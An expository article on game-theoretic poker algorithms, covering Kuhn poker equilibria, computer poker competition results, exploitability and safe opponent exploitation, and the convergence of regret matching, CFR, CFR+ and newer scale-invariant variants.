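Harold Kuhn noted in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) that many people thought bluffing made poker impossible to analyze mathematically. Kuhn's game has the same three cards and the same ante and bet sizes, but either player can hold any card and either can bet. Each player gets one card and the third stays face down. The first player checks or bets. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can check, which ends the hand, or bet, and then the first player calls or folds.

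The game has a family of equilibria, one for each number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3. The table shows how often each player bets or calls in these equilibria, according to *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026).

| | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player bets at the start | $\alpha$ | 0 | $3\alpha$ |
| First player checks, then calls a bet | 0 | $1/3 + \alpha$ | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
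| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Acting first is a disadvantage here because the second player always has more information. *Sandbagging in One-Card Poker* (Miao, 2014) found that allowing a raise doesn't change this value.

As in the one-bet game, both players bluff with one jack for every three kings they bet, and their opponents call two bluffs in three. If the first player bets with a jack, the second player is equally likely to hold a queen or a king, and calls a third of the time with the queen and always with the king.

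### Why one decision depends on another

A second player who holds a queen and faces a bet can't tell whether the first player has a jack or a king. Game theorists group situations that a player can't tell apart, like these two, into an information set. A strategy has to give each action the same probability in every situation in the set. Each player in Kuhn's game has six information sets, one for each combination of a card and a decision point.

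The best action at an information set depends on how likely each hidden situation is, and therefore on the opponent's strategy at earlier decisions, whereas the best move in chess depends only on the position on the board. In the one-bet game, when B holds the queen and A bets, B can't tell whether A has the jack or the king. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so it is better than folding only if more than a quarter of A's bets are bluffs.

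The right action with one hand also depends on how the player plays other hands. Suppose the first player in Kuhn's game checks with every king ($\alpha = 0$). If the second player then bets, the first player calls with these kings, so they need to call with a queen only a third of the time to make bluffs unprofitable. If the first player bets with every king ($\alpha = 1/3$), the checked hands include no kings, and the player has to call with a queen two thirds of the time.

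A player also cannot find the right frequency by comparing the actions at one information set. At the equilibrium of the one-bet game, B loses one chip on average whether B calls or folds, so every mixture of the two has the same expected loss. But A has no reason to change how often to bluff only if B calls two thirds of the time, and A decides whether to bluff before B acts. A program that looks only forward from the present situation, as a chess program can, will miss this effect on A's earlier decision.

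### Starting cards

Starting hands in Texas hold'em also form a circle. If both players stay in until all five shared cards are on the table, a pair of twos beats an ace and king of different suits about 53% of the time. The ace and king beat a jack and ten of the same suit about 59% of the time, and the jack and ten beat the twos about 54% of the time. The exact figures shift slightly with the suits. The twos start ahead of the ace and king, which usually have to make a pair to win. The jack and ten also need to improve to beat the twos, but they have more ways to make a straight or a flush. They start behind the ace and king.

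If two players chose from these three hands, the second to choose could always pick a favourite, but poker hands are dealt at random, so no one can answer a pair of twos by choosing the jack and ten. The circle of bluffing and calling doesn't depend on a circle among the cards. It appears in the one-bet game, where the cards are transitive because the king beats the queen and both beat the jack.

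### The Annual Computer Poker Competition

A circle appeared in the first Annual Computer Poker Competition, which the University of Alberta hosted in 2006. The programs played two-player limit hold'em, a form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Littman and Zinkevich report the results in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*. In one of the two events, each pair of programs played 40,000 hands. Alberta's Hyperborean beat the three others, but those three beat each other in a circle:

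- BluffBot won 0.53 small bets per hand from Monash BPP.
- Monash BPP won 1.17 from Teddy.
- Teddy won 0.19 from BluffBot.

(A small bet is the fixed bet of the first two betting rounds.)

The event ranked programs by total winnings. BluffBot came second because of its winnings from Monash BPP, and Teddy came last. Without Monash BPP, BluffBot would have lost an average of 0.120 small bets per hand and Teddy 0.109, putting Teddy slightly ahead. That gap is too small to say which program was stronger, but the change in order shows how much a ranking can depend on who else enters.

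The competition came to use two rules for choosing a winner. Under the "total bankroll" rule, the program with the highest total winnings wins, which rewards taking as much as possible from weak entrants. Under the "instant run-off" rule, the organisers repeatedly remove the program with the lowest total and recalculate the totals without it, so results against weak programs stop counting once those programs are out. AAAI, the artificial intelligence association whose conference hosted the event, said the 2007 competition would judge robustness and the ability to learn to exploit weaker opponents.

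The two rules often produced different winners. In two-player limit hold'em in 2010, PULPO won the total bankroll event and Rockhopper won the run-off, according to Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (2010). The no-limit winners differed that year too. In 2012, Hyperborean won all its two-player no-limit matches and the run-off, but came second in total bankroll. A member of the Alberta team explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* that the bankroll winner, Little.Rock, had taken a lot of chips from some of the weaker programs.

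### Playing against a tailored opponent

A tournament shows how a program does against the other entrants, but not how much a perfectly prepared opponent would win against it. For years, no one could calculate this for full limit hold'em. The game has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ states, and checking them all at three billion per second would take ten years.

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut the time needed to compute a best response to about a day. Their method goes through the possible sequences of shared cards and bets, which both players can see. At each point, it keeps a list of the probabilities that the opponent would have got there with each possible hand. The same list works for every hand the best-responding player might hold, so the program consults the opponent's strategy only once instead of up to 1,326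 times. They also sorted hands by strength to compare them faster at showdown, treated equivalent suits as one, and split the game into 24,570 parts for 72 processors to work on simultaneously.

The next table shows some of the programs from the 2010 competition. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand and equals one small bet.

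| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, run-off version | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean, total bankroll version | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |
| Always folding | | 750 |

Rockhopper won the run-off, but a tailored opponent could win more than twice as much from it as from Hyperborean. PULPO, the total bankroll winner, was among the most exploitable programs tested. It did not use a mixed strategy because its designer had accepted some exploitability in exchange for better results against weak opponents. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to win the full 135 units per hand from Hyperborean without knowing its complete strategy in advance. For comparison, a strong human professional aims to win about 50.

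In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and the version used in the competition has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, so calculating exploitability exactly is infeasible. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simpler test player. It knows the opponent's strategy, so it can update the exact probability of each hand the opponent might hold after every action. For each possible bet, it calculates its average winnings, assuming the opponent either folds at once or stays in with no further betting by either side. It then chooses the action with the highest average. A true best response would win at least as much, so the test player's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

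The test player won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of the four competition programs, which would have lost only 0.75 by always folding. Yet the three best programs in the 2016 competition had finished less than 0.024 big blinds per hand apart. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, although it had lost to Slumbot, one of the others. Most of the programs' losses to the test player came from the way they simplify the game before solving it, by treating similar hands as the same.

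A low score in this test doesn't prove that a program is safe. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only a few bet sizes. When the test player used only those sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although a true best response limited to the same sizes would have won 0.09. When the test player chose from 56 betting options, but only in the last two rounds, it won 2.4 big blinds per hand.

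### Exploiting opponents and staying safe

An equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, but it may also fail to profit from an opponent's mistakes. In the one-bet game, A's equilibrium strategy wins exactly a third of a chip whatever B does, even if B always folds. Murgoci and colleagues calculated that in Kuhn's game their equilibrium strategy, averaged over both seats, only breaks even against a "Nit" that bets and calls only with kings. A best response wins a quarter of a chip per hand against it.

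To win more, a player has to leave the equilibrium and take a risk. If A thinks B always folds, A can bluff with every jack, which wins one chip per hand if A is right but nothing on average if B always calls. Bluffing with two jacks in three wins an average of 2/3 of a chip if B folds and 1/6 if B calls. Relative to the equilibrium, A risks losing half a chip for every chip it could gain.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves an exact trade-off of this kind for matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a chip if the coins match and loses a chip if they don't. Suppose the first player expects heads and therefore shows heads with probability $(1+\lambda)/2$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If the opponent does show heads, the first player wins $\lambda$ on average, which is $1 - \lambda$ less than the best reply would win.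 If the opponent always shows tails, the first player loses $\lambda$ on average, which is $1 + \lambda$ less than the best reply would win. No strategy can reduce one of these shortfalls without increasing the other.

Larger games offer a better trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) introduced the restricted Nash response in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. The method starts from a model of how the opponent plays and a number $p$ between 0 and 1. It then solves a modified game in which, with probability $p$, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand, and otherwise may play in any way. With $p = 0$ the solution is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model. They proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than this solution.

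In the one-bet game, this method makes A's strategy change abruptly as $p$ increases. Suppose B always folds in the model. If $p$ is below 1/3, B's free play can still bring the overall calling rate up to two thirds, so A keeps bluffing with one jack in three. If $p$ is above 1/3, it can't, and A should bluff with every jack. Hold'em has far more decisions, and in the experiments the trade-off was gradual. Most of the gain against the model came with only a small part of the full increase in exploitability.

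One opponent in those experiments was A60, a failed earlier program that was very easy to beat. The table compares three ways of playing against A60 and seven other programs, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against the seven others | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium strategy | +93 | 0 to +123 | +56 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | −45 to +63 | +78 |
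| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 to −305 | −142 |

The best response won far more from A60 but lost heavily to every other opponent. The restricted response, with $p$ chosen to keep its exploitability near 100, won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium strategy did and never lost more than 45.

Johanson and colleagues also gave a program four such responses, built against four different opponents, and let it choose among them during 1,000-hand matches based on its results. It won more against two unfamiliar programs than the near-equilibrium strategy did. A version that chose among best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

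Later researchers refined the method. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling let $p$ vary between information sets, so that a program can rely more on its model where it has often seen the opponent act. In big games, even the starting strategy is somewhat exploitable, so in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) measure safety against the worst result that strategy could suffer instead of the value of the game. This leaves some room to exploit opponents.

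AlphaExploitem (Murgoci et al., 2026) learns to exploit opponents without building an explicit model of them. It is a neural network that takes as input the cards and bets of the current hand and the record of all previous hands against the same opponent. It trained against earlier versions of itself and against simple weak players, such as a "maniac" that nearly always raises and a "folder" that nearly always folds.

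The games were Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. Leduc hold'em uses six cards (three ranks in two suits), with one private card per player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. The table shows average winnings in chips per hand. "History hidden" means the same trained network couldn't see previous hands.

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem | Best responses |
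|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, weak players from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new weak players | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, weak players from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new weak players | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In Leduc, the network won more than twice as much as the equilibrium strategy and 60% to 72% of the maximum. Without the record, it did no better than the equilibrium strategy against new players, so most of its advantage came from adapting to its current opponent.

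These results are less informative about safety. Murgoci and colleagues tested safety by playing AlphaExploitem against an equilibrium strategy, and it came close to breaking even. But a bad strategy can do as well as a perfect one against an equilibrium opponent. In the one-bet game, a B who always folds loses a third of a chip per hand to an equilibrium A, the same as a perfect B, but would lose a whole chip per hand to an A who always bluffs. The weak players in the tests also followed fixed rules and never adapted to AlphaExploitem.

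Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, limit the risk directly. Their program counts how often the opponent takes each action in each type of situation, and adds a habit to its model only when the evidence clearly separates it from equilibrium play. It then computes restricted responses for several values of $p$. Before using a response, it calculates its exact exploitability and rejects it if that exceeds a set limit. An error in the model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't make it more exploitable than the limit allows.

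In 800-hand matches of Leduc hold'em against 24 flawed opponents, the program's exploitability stayed within its budget of 0.15 chips per hand, and it won 0.21 chips per hand by the end of the match. Another method used the same evidence but played a best response to the model of the opponent in half of all hands and the equilibrium in the rest. It won 0.23, but its exploitability reached 2.04. A best response with full knowledge of the opponent would have won 1.17.

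Much of that gap comes from a lack of evidence. It takes about a thousand observations to detect that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each type of situation. Of the twelve opponents with small flaws spread over all their decisions, the program found something to exploit in only one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000.

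Li and Huang also tested an opponent that takes advantage of the circle of counter-strategies. It starts with an obvious weakness, waits until the program changes its strategy to exploit it, and then plays a best response to the new strategy. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 without the budget.

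## Counterfactual regret minimisation and the average strategy, from 2007

To exploit opponents safely, a player needs an equilibrium strategy to fall back on. The standard method for computing one in poker is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which researchers at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007. Two learners play each other many times and adjust their strategies after every round. These strategies cycle through bluffing, calling and folding, and the programmers use the average strategy over all rounds as the answer.

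### Regret matching

A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned so far by always choosing it. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the example of a player who chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, earning one point more, and scissors would have won, earning two points more, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2.

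Regret matching chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. This player would next choose paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. If $R(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$ and $R^+(a)$ is the larger of $R(a)$ and zero, the rule is

$$x(a) = \frac{R^+(a)}{\sum_b R^+(b)}.$$

If no action has positive regret, regret matching can use any strategy, and programs usually give every action the same probability. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) introduced regret matching in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* as a model of how players might adapt. Its mathematics goes back to a theorem David Blackwell published in 1956.

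In self-play, a program can calculate each action's expected score instead of drawing actions at random. The table shows twelve rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which both players start with rock. Their strategies are always identical to each other, so each player's expected score is zero in every round.

| Round | Current strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Its exploitability | Regrets after the round | Average strategy | Its exploitability |
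|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 0, 1, −1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 1 | −1, 1, 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 1 | −2, 1, 1 | 33%, 67%, 0% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | −2, 0.5, 1.5 | 25%, 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0%, 25%, 75% | 0.50 | −1.5, −0.25, 1.75 | 20%, 55%, 25% | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 1 | −0.5, −1.25, 1.75 | 17%, 46%, 38% | 0.29 |
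| 7 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 1 | 0.5, −2.25, 1.75 | 14%, 39%, 46% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 22%, 0%, 78% | 0.78 | 1.28, −2.81, 1.53 | 15%, 34%, 50% | 0.19 |
| 9 | 46%, 0%, 54% | 0.54 | 1.82, −2.89, 1.07 | 19%, 31%, 51% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 63%, 0%, 37% | 0.37 | 2.19, −2.64, 0.44 | 23%, 28%, 49% | 0.22 |
| 11 | 83%, 0%, 17% | 0.66 | 2.36, −1.97, −0.39 | 29%, 25%, 46% | 0.21 |
| 12 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 2.36, −0.97, −1.39 | 34%, 23%, 43% | 0.20 |

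The players still go from rock to paper to scissors and back, but they now pass through mixtures on the way. The current strategy can never reach equilibrium in this run, because the three regrets always add up to zero. At least one of them is therefore not positive, so the players leave out at least one action in every round. The least exploitable strategy that leaves out an action plays one move two thirds of the time and the move it beats one third of the time, and it loses a third of a point per round to the best reply. The strategy in round 10 comes close to that limit.

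Regret matching keeps regret low whatever the opponent does. In each round, the regret for action $a$ changes by $g(a)$, which is the action's score minus the player's expected score. The player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so

$$\sum_a R^+(a)\,g(a) = 0.$$

The change is at right angles to the vector of positive regrets, so by Pythagoras's theorem the sum of the squared positive regrets grows by at most $\sum_a g(a)^2$ per round. With $n$ actions whose scores differ by at most $L$, this is at most $nL^2$. After $T$ rounds no regret exceeds $L\sqrt{nT}$, so the average regret per round is at most $L\sqrt{n/T}$, which falls to zero. Any rule whose average regret falls to zero is a form of no-regret learning.

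### Why the averages approach equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret for both players makes their average strategies nearly an equilibrium, and the proof takes a few lines. Let the players use strategies $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and $y_1, \dots, y_T$, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, and let $S$ be the first player's total score. A fixed strategy's total score against all the $y_t$ is $T$ times its score against $\bar y$. The two players' regrets are therefore

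$$R_1 = T\max_{x'} u(x', \bar y) - S, \qquad R_2 = S - T\min_{y'} u(\bar x, y').$$

Adding them cancels $S$ and leaves

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{T} = \max_{x'} u(x', \bar y) - \min_{y'} u(\bar x, y') = \text{NashConv}(\bar x, \bar y).$$

If each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, NashConv is at most $2\varepsilon$. In the table, each player's highest regret after twelve rounds is 2.36, so NashConv is 2 × 2.36 / 12 = 0.39. The last column shows half of that, 0.20.

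Nothing in the proof requires the current strategies to settle. It does require a zero-sum game, because otherwise the two players' scores don't cancel.

After twelve rounds of rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play has an exploitability of 1/6, slightly better than regret matching's 0.20. The advantage of regret matching is that its error is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ in every two-player zero-sum game, including games built to make fictitious play converge very slowly.

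### From one choice to a whole hand of poker

One could apply regret matching directly to poker by treating each complete plan for a hand as one action. In Kuhn's three-card game, each player has only 64 such plans. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) put the number for Leduc hold'em above $10^{86}$ in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*.

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) avoided this problem in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* by giving every information set its own regret-matching learner, which chooses only among the actions available there. Leduc hold'em has just 288 information sets.

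The counterfactual value gives each learner a score for each of its actions. An action is scored at an information set, which is a group of situations that the player can't tell apart. For each situation, the program multiplies the average result of taking the action by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there, then adds up the products. It leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, as if the player had deliberately played to reach that situation, so the learner can still improve its choices in situations the player now avoids.

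In the one-bet game, A holds a king or a jack and B holds a queen. Suppose A bets every king and half the jacks, and B calls half the time. When B faces a bet, the king has weight 1/2 and the jack has weight 1/4.

- Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, so its counterfactual value is −2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = −1/2.
- Folding loses one chip either way, so its value is −3/4.

B's even mixture of calling and folding is worth −5/8, so the regret is +1/8 for calling and −1/8 for folding, and B calls every bet in the next round. The same calculation for A's jack gives bluffing a regret of +1/8, so A bluffs with every jack.

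Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. The gain from switching to another strategy splits into gains at the separate information sets. Each of these counts in proportion to the probability that the new strategy's own choices lead there, which is at most one. If payoffs span a range of $\Delta$ and a player has $|I|$ information sets with at most $n$ actions each, the average regret after $T$ rounds is at most

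$$\frac{\Delta\,|I|\,\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

For Kuhn's game the bound is about $34/\sqrt{T}$, so guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 chips takes 11.5 million rounds. In practice, CFR converges much faster than the bound.

CFR's average strategy weights each past strategy at an information set by the probability that the player's own choices would have led there. To see why, suppose one version of a player always checks a queen and then calls any bet, while another always bets a queen but would fold if it had checked and then faced a bet. If the player picks one version at random, only the first can face a bet after checking a queen, so the player always calls there. An unweighted average of the two versions' choices would have the player call only half the time.

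Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit hold'em. They sorted hands of similar strength into ten groups in each betting round, which cut the game from about $9 \times 10^{17}$ states to $1.65 \times 10^{12}$. In each training iteration, the program drew one combination of groups for the two players and updated only the 6,378 information sets that the combination could reach. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a best response within the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy.

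A version with eight groups per round beat all four bankroll entrants from the 2006 competition, including Hyperborean, by 106 to 746 thousandths of a small bet per hand. But low exploitability in a simplified game doesn't limit losses in the real one. Hyperborean's 2007 entry, which Alberta built with a variant of CFR, could be exploited for 298 thousandths of a big blind per hand in full hold'em.

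### CFR+ and the solution of limit hold'em

Removing the simplification meant solving a game with $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ information sets, even after treating equivalent suits as one. This was about a thousand times larger than any imperfect-information game solved before. Oskari Tammelin's faster version of the method, CFR+, made it possible. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, list four changes:

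- It resets any negative regret to zero after each round.
- The players take turns updating, so the second responds to the first player's newest strategy.
- Later strategies count for more in the average, with the strategy of round $t$ getting weight $t$.
- It goes through the whole game in every round instead of sampling.

The reset matters most. The table shows how often A bluffs with a jack and how often B calls in the one-bet game, with and without the reset. Both players start at one half and update simultaneously.

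| Round | A bluffs, no reset | B calls, no reset | A bluffs, with reset | B calls, with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 84% | 23% |
| 7 | 0% | 20% | 100% | 77% |

In round 2, A bluffs with every jack, so folding is a serious mistake and B's regret for it drops to −9/8. A soon stops bluffing, so B should fold. Without the reset, B keeps calling until round 7, because the regret for folding must first climb back above zero. With the reset, B starts folding in round 4, but both versions still cycle.

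The proven bound for CFR+ has the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ shape as CFR's, but CFR+ performs much better in practice. In a lopsided version of matching pennies, Tammelin and colleagues found that CFR+ brought exploitability down to 0.001 in 343 rounds, while CFR needed 3,539. In random games with 1,000 actions per player, CFR+ needed 83 rounds and CFR needed 510. Their partial explanation is that a player using regret matching with the reset has low regret even compared with someone who switches actions a few times during play, whereas ordinary regret matching can do very badly by that standard. According to *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026), having the players take turns updating also speeds up convergence considerably in experiments.

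Bowling and colleagues ran CFR+ on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Storing the regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes, so they rounded and compressed the numbers to fit them into 10.9 terabytes. After 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They called the resulting program Cepheus.

Bowling and colleagues based their target of one thousandth of a big blind per hand on a lifetime of play. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day for 70 years, plays about 61 million hands. Even after that many hands, a perfect opponent of Cepheus would have about a one-in-twenty chance of being behind through bad luck. They therefore describe the game as "essentially" solved. The Cepheus computation also shows that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand under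 perfect play.

The team tested older programs against Cepheus, an almost perfect player. Hyperborean's 2009 entry was much more exploitable than its 2008 entry (441 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 267), but it lost slightly less to Cepheus (19, compared with 22).

### No-limit poker and more than two players

No-limit hold'em is too large to solve this way, and its strongest programs combined CFR with calculations during play. DeepStack, which a team led from Alberta described in 2017, ran CFR again at each decision. It looked only a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate counterfactual values beyond that point. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, computed a strategy for a simplified game in advance, then refined that strategy for the later parts of each hand as play reached them. Pluribus used a similar two-stage method for six players in 2019.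 *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* explains that two-stage programs like these have to compute the advance strategy by sampling, because the game is too large to go through even a moderate number of times.

DeepStack and Libratus played two-player games, where the equilibrium proof applies. The proof fails with three or more players, even though their scores still add up to zero. The sum of their regrets no longer equals the NashConv of the average strategies, because averaging each player's strategy separately loses the correlation between players. Suppose two opponents always act alike, both betting in half the hands and both folding in the other half. A third player never sees one bet and the other fold, but if the opponents play their average strategies independently, this happens half the time. A strategy with no regret against the original play may therefore be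 a poor reply to the averages.

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem holds for any number of players, but its conclusion is weaker. With their procedure, the frequencies with which combinations of actions occur approach the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by consistently replacing one action with another. Such an equilibrium can require players' actions to be correlated, so it doesn't give each player a separate strategy to follow.

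Even an exact Nash equilibrium protects a player less in six-player poker than in two-player poker. No player can gain by deviating alone, but one player's deviation can still make another lose chips to a third. The evidence for the method in six-player poker therefore comes from results in play, where Pluribus beat professional players.

### The cost of keeping an average

A program that uses the average strategy has to store two numbers for every action at every information set, the regret and the running average. In a game the size of hold'em, storing the average adds terabytes. The poor early strategies also stay in the average and slow its improvement.

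With neural networks, there may be no simple way to compute the average strategy. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) describes Deep CFR, which replaces the table of regrets with a network that estimates them from the cards and the betting. Regret matching turns these estimates into the current strategy. The latest network doesn't contain the average of the earlier strategies, and averaging the weights of several networks doesn't produce it either. Deep CFR therefore saves samples of the strategies from all rounds and trains a second network to imitate their average. The second network's approximation error adds to the error from the estimated regrets.

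A program could instead save every network and pick one at random before each hand, but then it would have to store them all.

### Whether the current strategy is enough

Bowling and colleagues had already discarded the average strategy they computed for hold'em because it was more exploitable than CFR+'s current strategy, which Cepheus plays. In their experiments, the exploitability of the current strategy kept falling towards zero. Tammelin and colleagues found that CFR+'s current strategy also converged in Rhode Island hold'em, a small test game with about four million information sets. It converged faster than the average strategy of ordinary CFR, whose current strategy didn't converge.

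They had no proof that this would happen in other games, and it doesn't always. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) tested the following game. The numbers are what the first player pays the second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Centre** | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

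In the only equilibrium, the first player chooses the rows with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, the second player chooses the columns with probabilities 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4, and the first player loses 1/4 on average. After Cai and colleagues ran regret matching with the reset for 100,000 rounds, NashConv for the current strategies was still around 0.1. Letting the players take turns didn't help, and neither did a "predictive" version, in which each player chooses as if the last round's payoffs were about to repeat. Combining prediction with turn-taking did make the current strategies converge in this game, though nobody had proved that it would in general.

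They also proved that regret matching with the reset converges when each player's equilibrium strategy is the only best response to the other's. No equilibrium that requires bluffing meets this condition, because a player who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them.

Part of the trouble is the step that turns regrets into probabilities. If a player's regrets for two actions are 0.01 and 0, the player always chooses the first action, but raising the second regret by 0.01 makes the strategy an even split. If the regrets are 10 and 0, the same increase barely changes the strategy. *Regret Matching+* (2023) showed how unstable play can become when regrets are small, and proposed "smoothed" versions that never let a player's regrets add up to less than one.

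Cai and colleagues proved that the current strategies of two smoothed versions converge to an equilibrium. After $t$ rounds, the best strategies the players have played so far have a NashConv of order $1/\sqrt{t}$. If the players restart the method whenever their steps have halved in size, convergence becomes linear, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per round.

But smoothing requires a step size suited to the game's payoffs. Ordinary regret matching is scale-invariant, so multiplying all payoffs by a thousand leaves every strategy unchanged. This is valuable in poker, where counterfactual values are weighted by the probability of reaching an information set. These values can be millions of times smaller in one part of the game than in another, so a step size that works in one part will be wrong in the other.

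### Scale-invariant versions, 2025 and 2026

*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) introduced IREG-PRM+, a scale-invariant method with faster convergence guarantees. A player's regrets form a vector, and the longer it is, the less a given change in payoffs moves the strategy, so its length sets the step size. In the predictive version that Cai and colleagues tested, the vector can shrink, which lets the strategy change sharply again. IREG-PRM+ keeps the vector from shrinking.

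Suppose the regrets are 3 and 4, which form an arrow of length 5, so the player chooses the two actions with probabilities 3/7 and 4/7. The player predicts payoffs of 2 and 0. Adding these to the regrets gives 5 and 4, a longer arrow. The method then subtracts the same number from both regrets to bring the length back to 5. Here that number is 1, which gives regrets of 4 and 3 and probabilities of 4/7 and 3/7. The prediction has turned the arrow without changing its length. Once the real payoffs are known, the method corrects for the prediction error, and this correction never shortens the arrow.

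Zhang and colleagues proved that the average strategy's NashConv falls like $1/T$, and that at least one of the first $T$ current strategies has a NashConv of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Each round requires calculating the payoffs twice, once to make the prediction and once to correct it.

Three further papers in the autumn of 2026 filled most of the gaps for games that fit in a payoff table:

- Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, proved that the arrow's length always levels off. The step size therefore settles, and the current strategies converge to a single equilibrium, even in games that have several. Close to a unique equilibrium, convergence is linear if the final step size is small enough. In 216 random games, every run with a clear limit met this condition.
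- Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, showed that a player can reuse the last round's payoffs as the prediction, which halves the work per round. The guarantees of Zhang and colleagues still hold, whether the players update together or in turn, and NashConv for the current strategies goes to zero.
- Li and Huang (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, found the rate for this cheaper method. At best, the distance to equilibrium halves every two rounds once play is close. In larger games, taking turns nearly doubles the speed.

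The next table compares the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games.

| Method | Payoff calculations per round | Step size to choose | NashConv of the average after $T$ rounds | Current strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret matching with reset | 1 | no | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | can fail to converge |
| Smoothed versions | 1 or 2 | yes | $1/T$ | converges, linearly with restarts |
| IREG-PRM+ | 2 | no | $1/T$ | converges, linearly near a unique equilibrium if the final step size is small enough |
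| Reusing the last payoffs | 1 | no | $1/T$ | converges, linearly near equilibrium under similar conditions |

The linear rates all depend on the game. Li and Huang cite an earlier result that no method that remembers all past regrets can guarantee one convergence rate for its current strategy across all games.

For poker, a program runs one of these methods at every information set. Zhang and colleagues did this in Kuhn's game, Leduc hold'em and three other small games, and also tested the three-by-three game above. No method was best in all six. With the new method, the current strategy appeared to converge linearly in every game, whichever way the players updated. It eventually overtook discounted CFR, a popular version of CFR that gives early rounds less weight, except in Leduc hold'em, where the average strategy of discounted CFR stayed slightly ahead. When the methods were compared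 by the number of payoff calculations, a version that makes only one per player per round always did best, although the original guarantees covered only the version that makes two.

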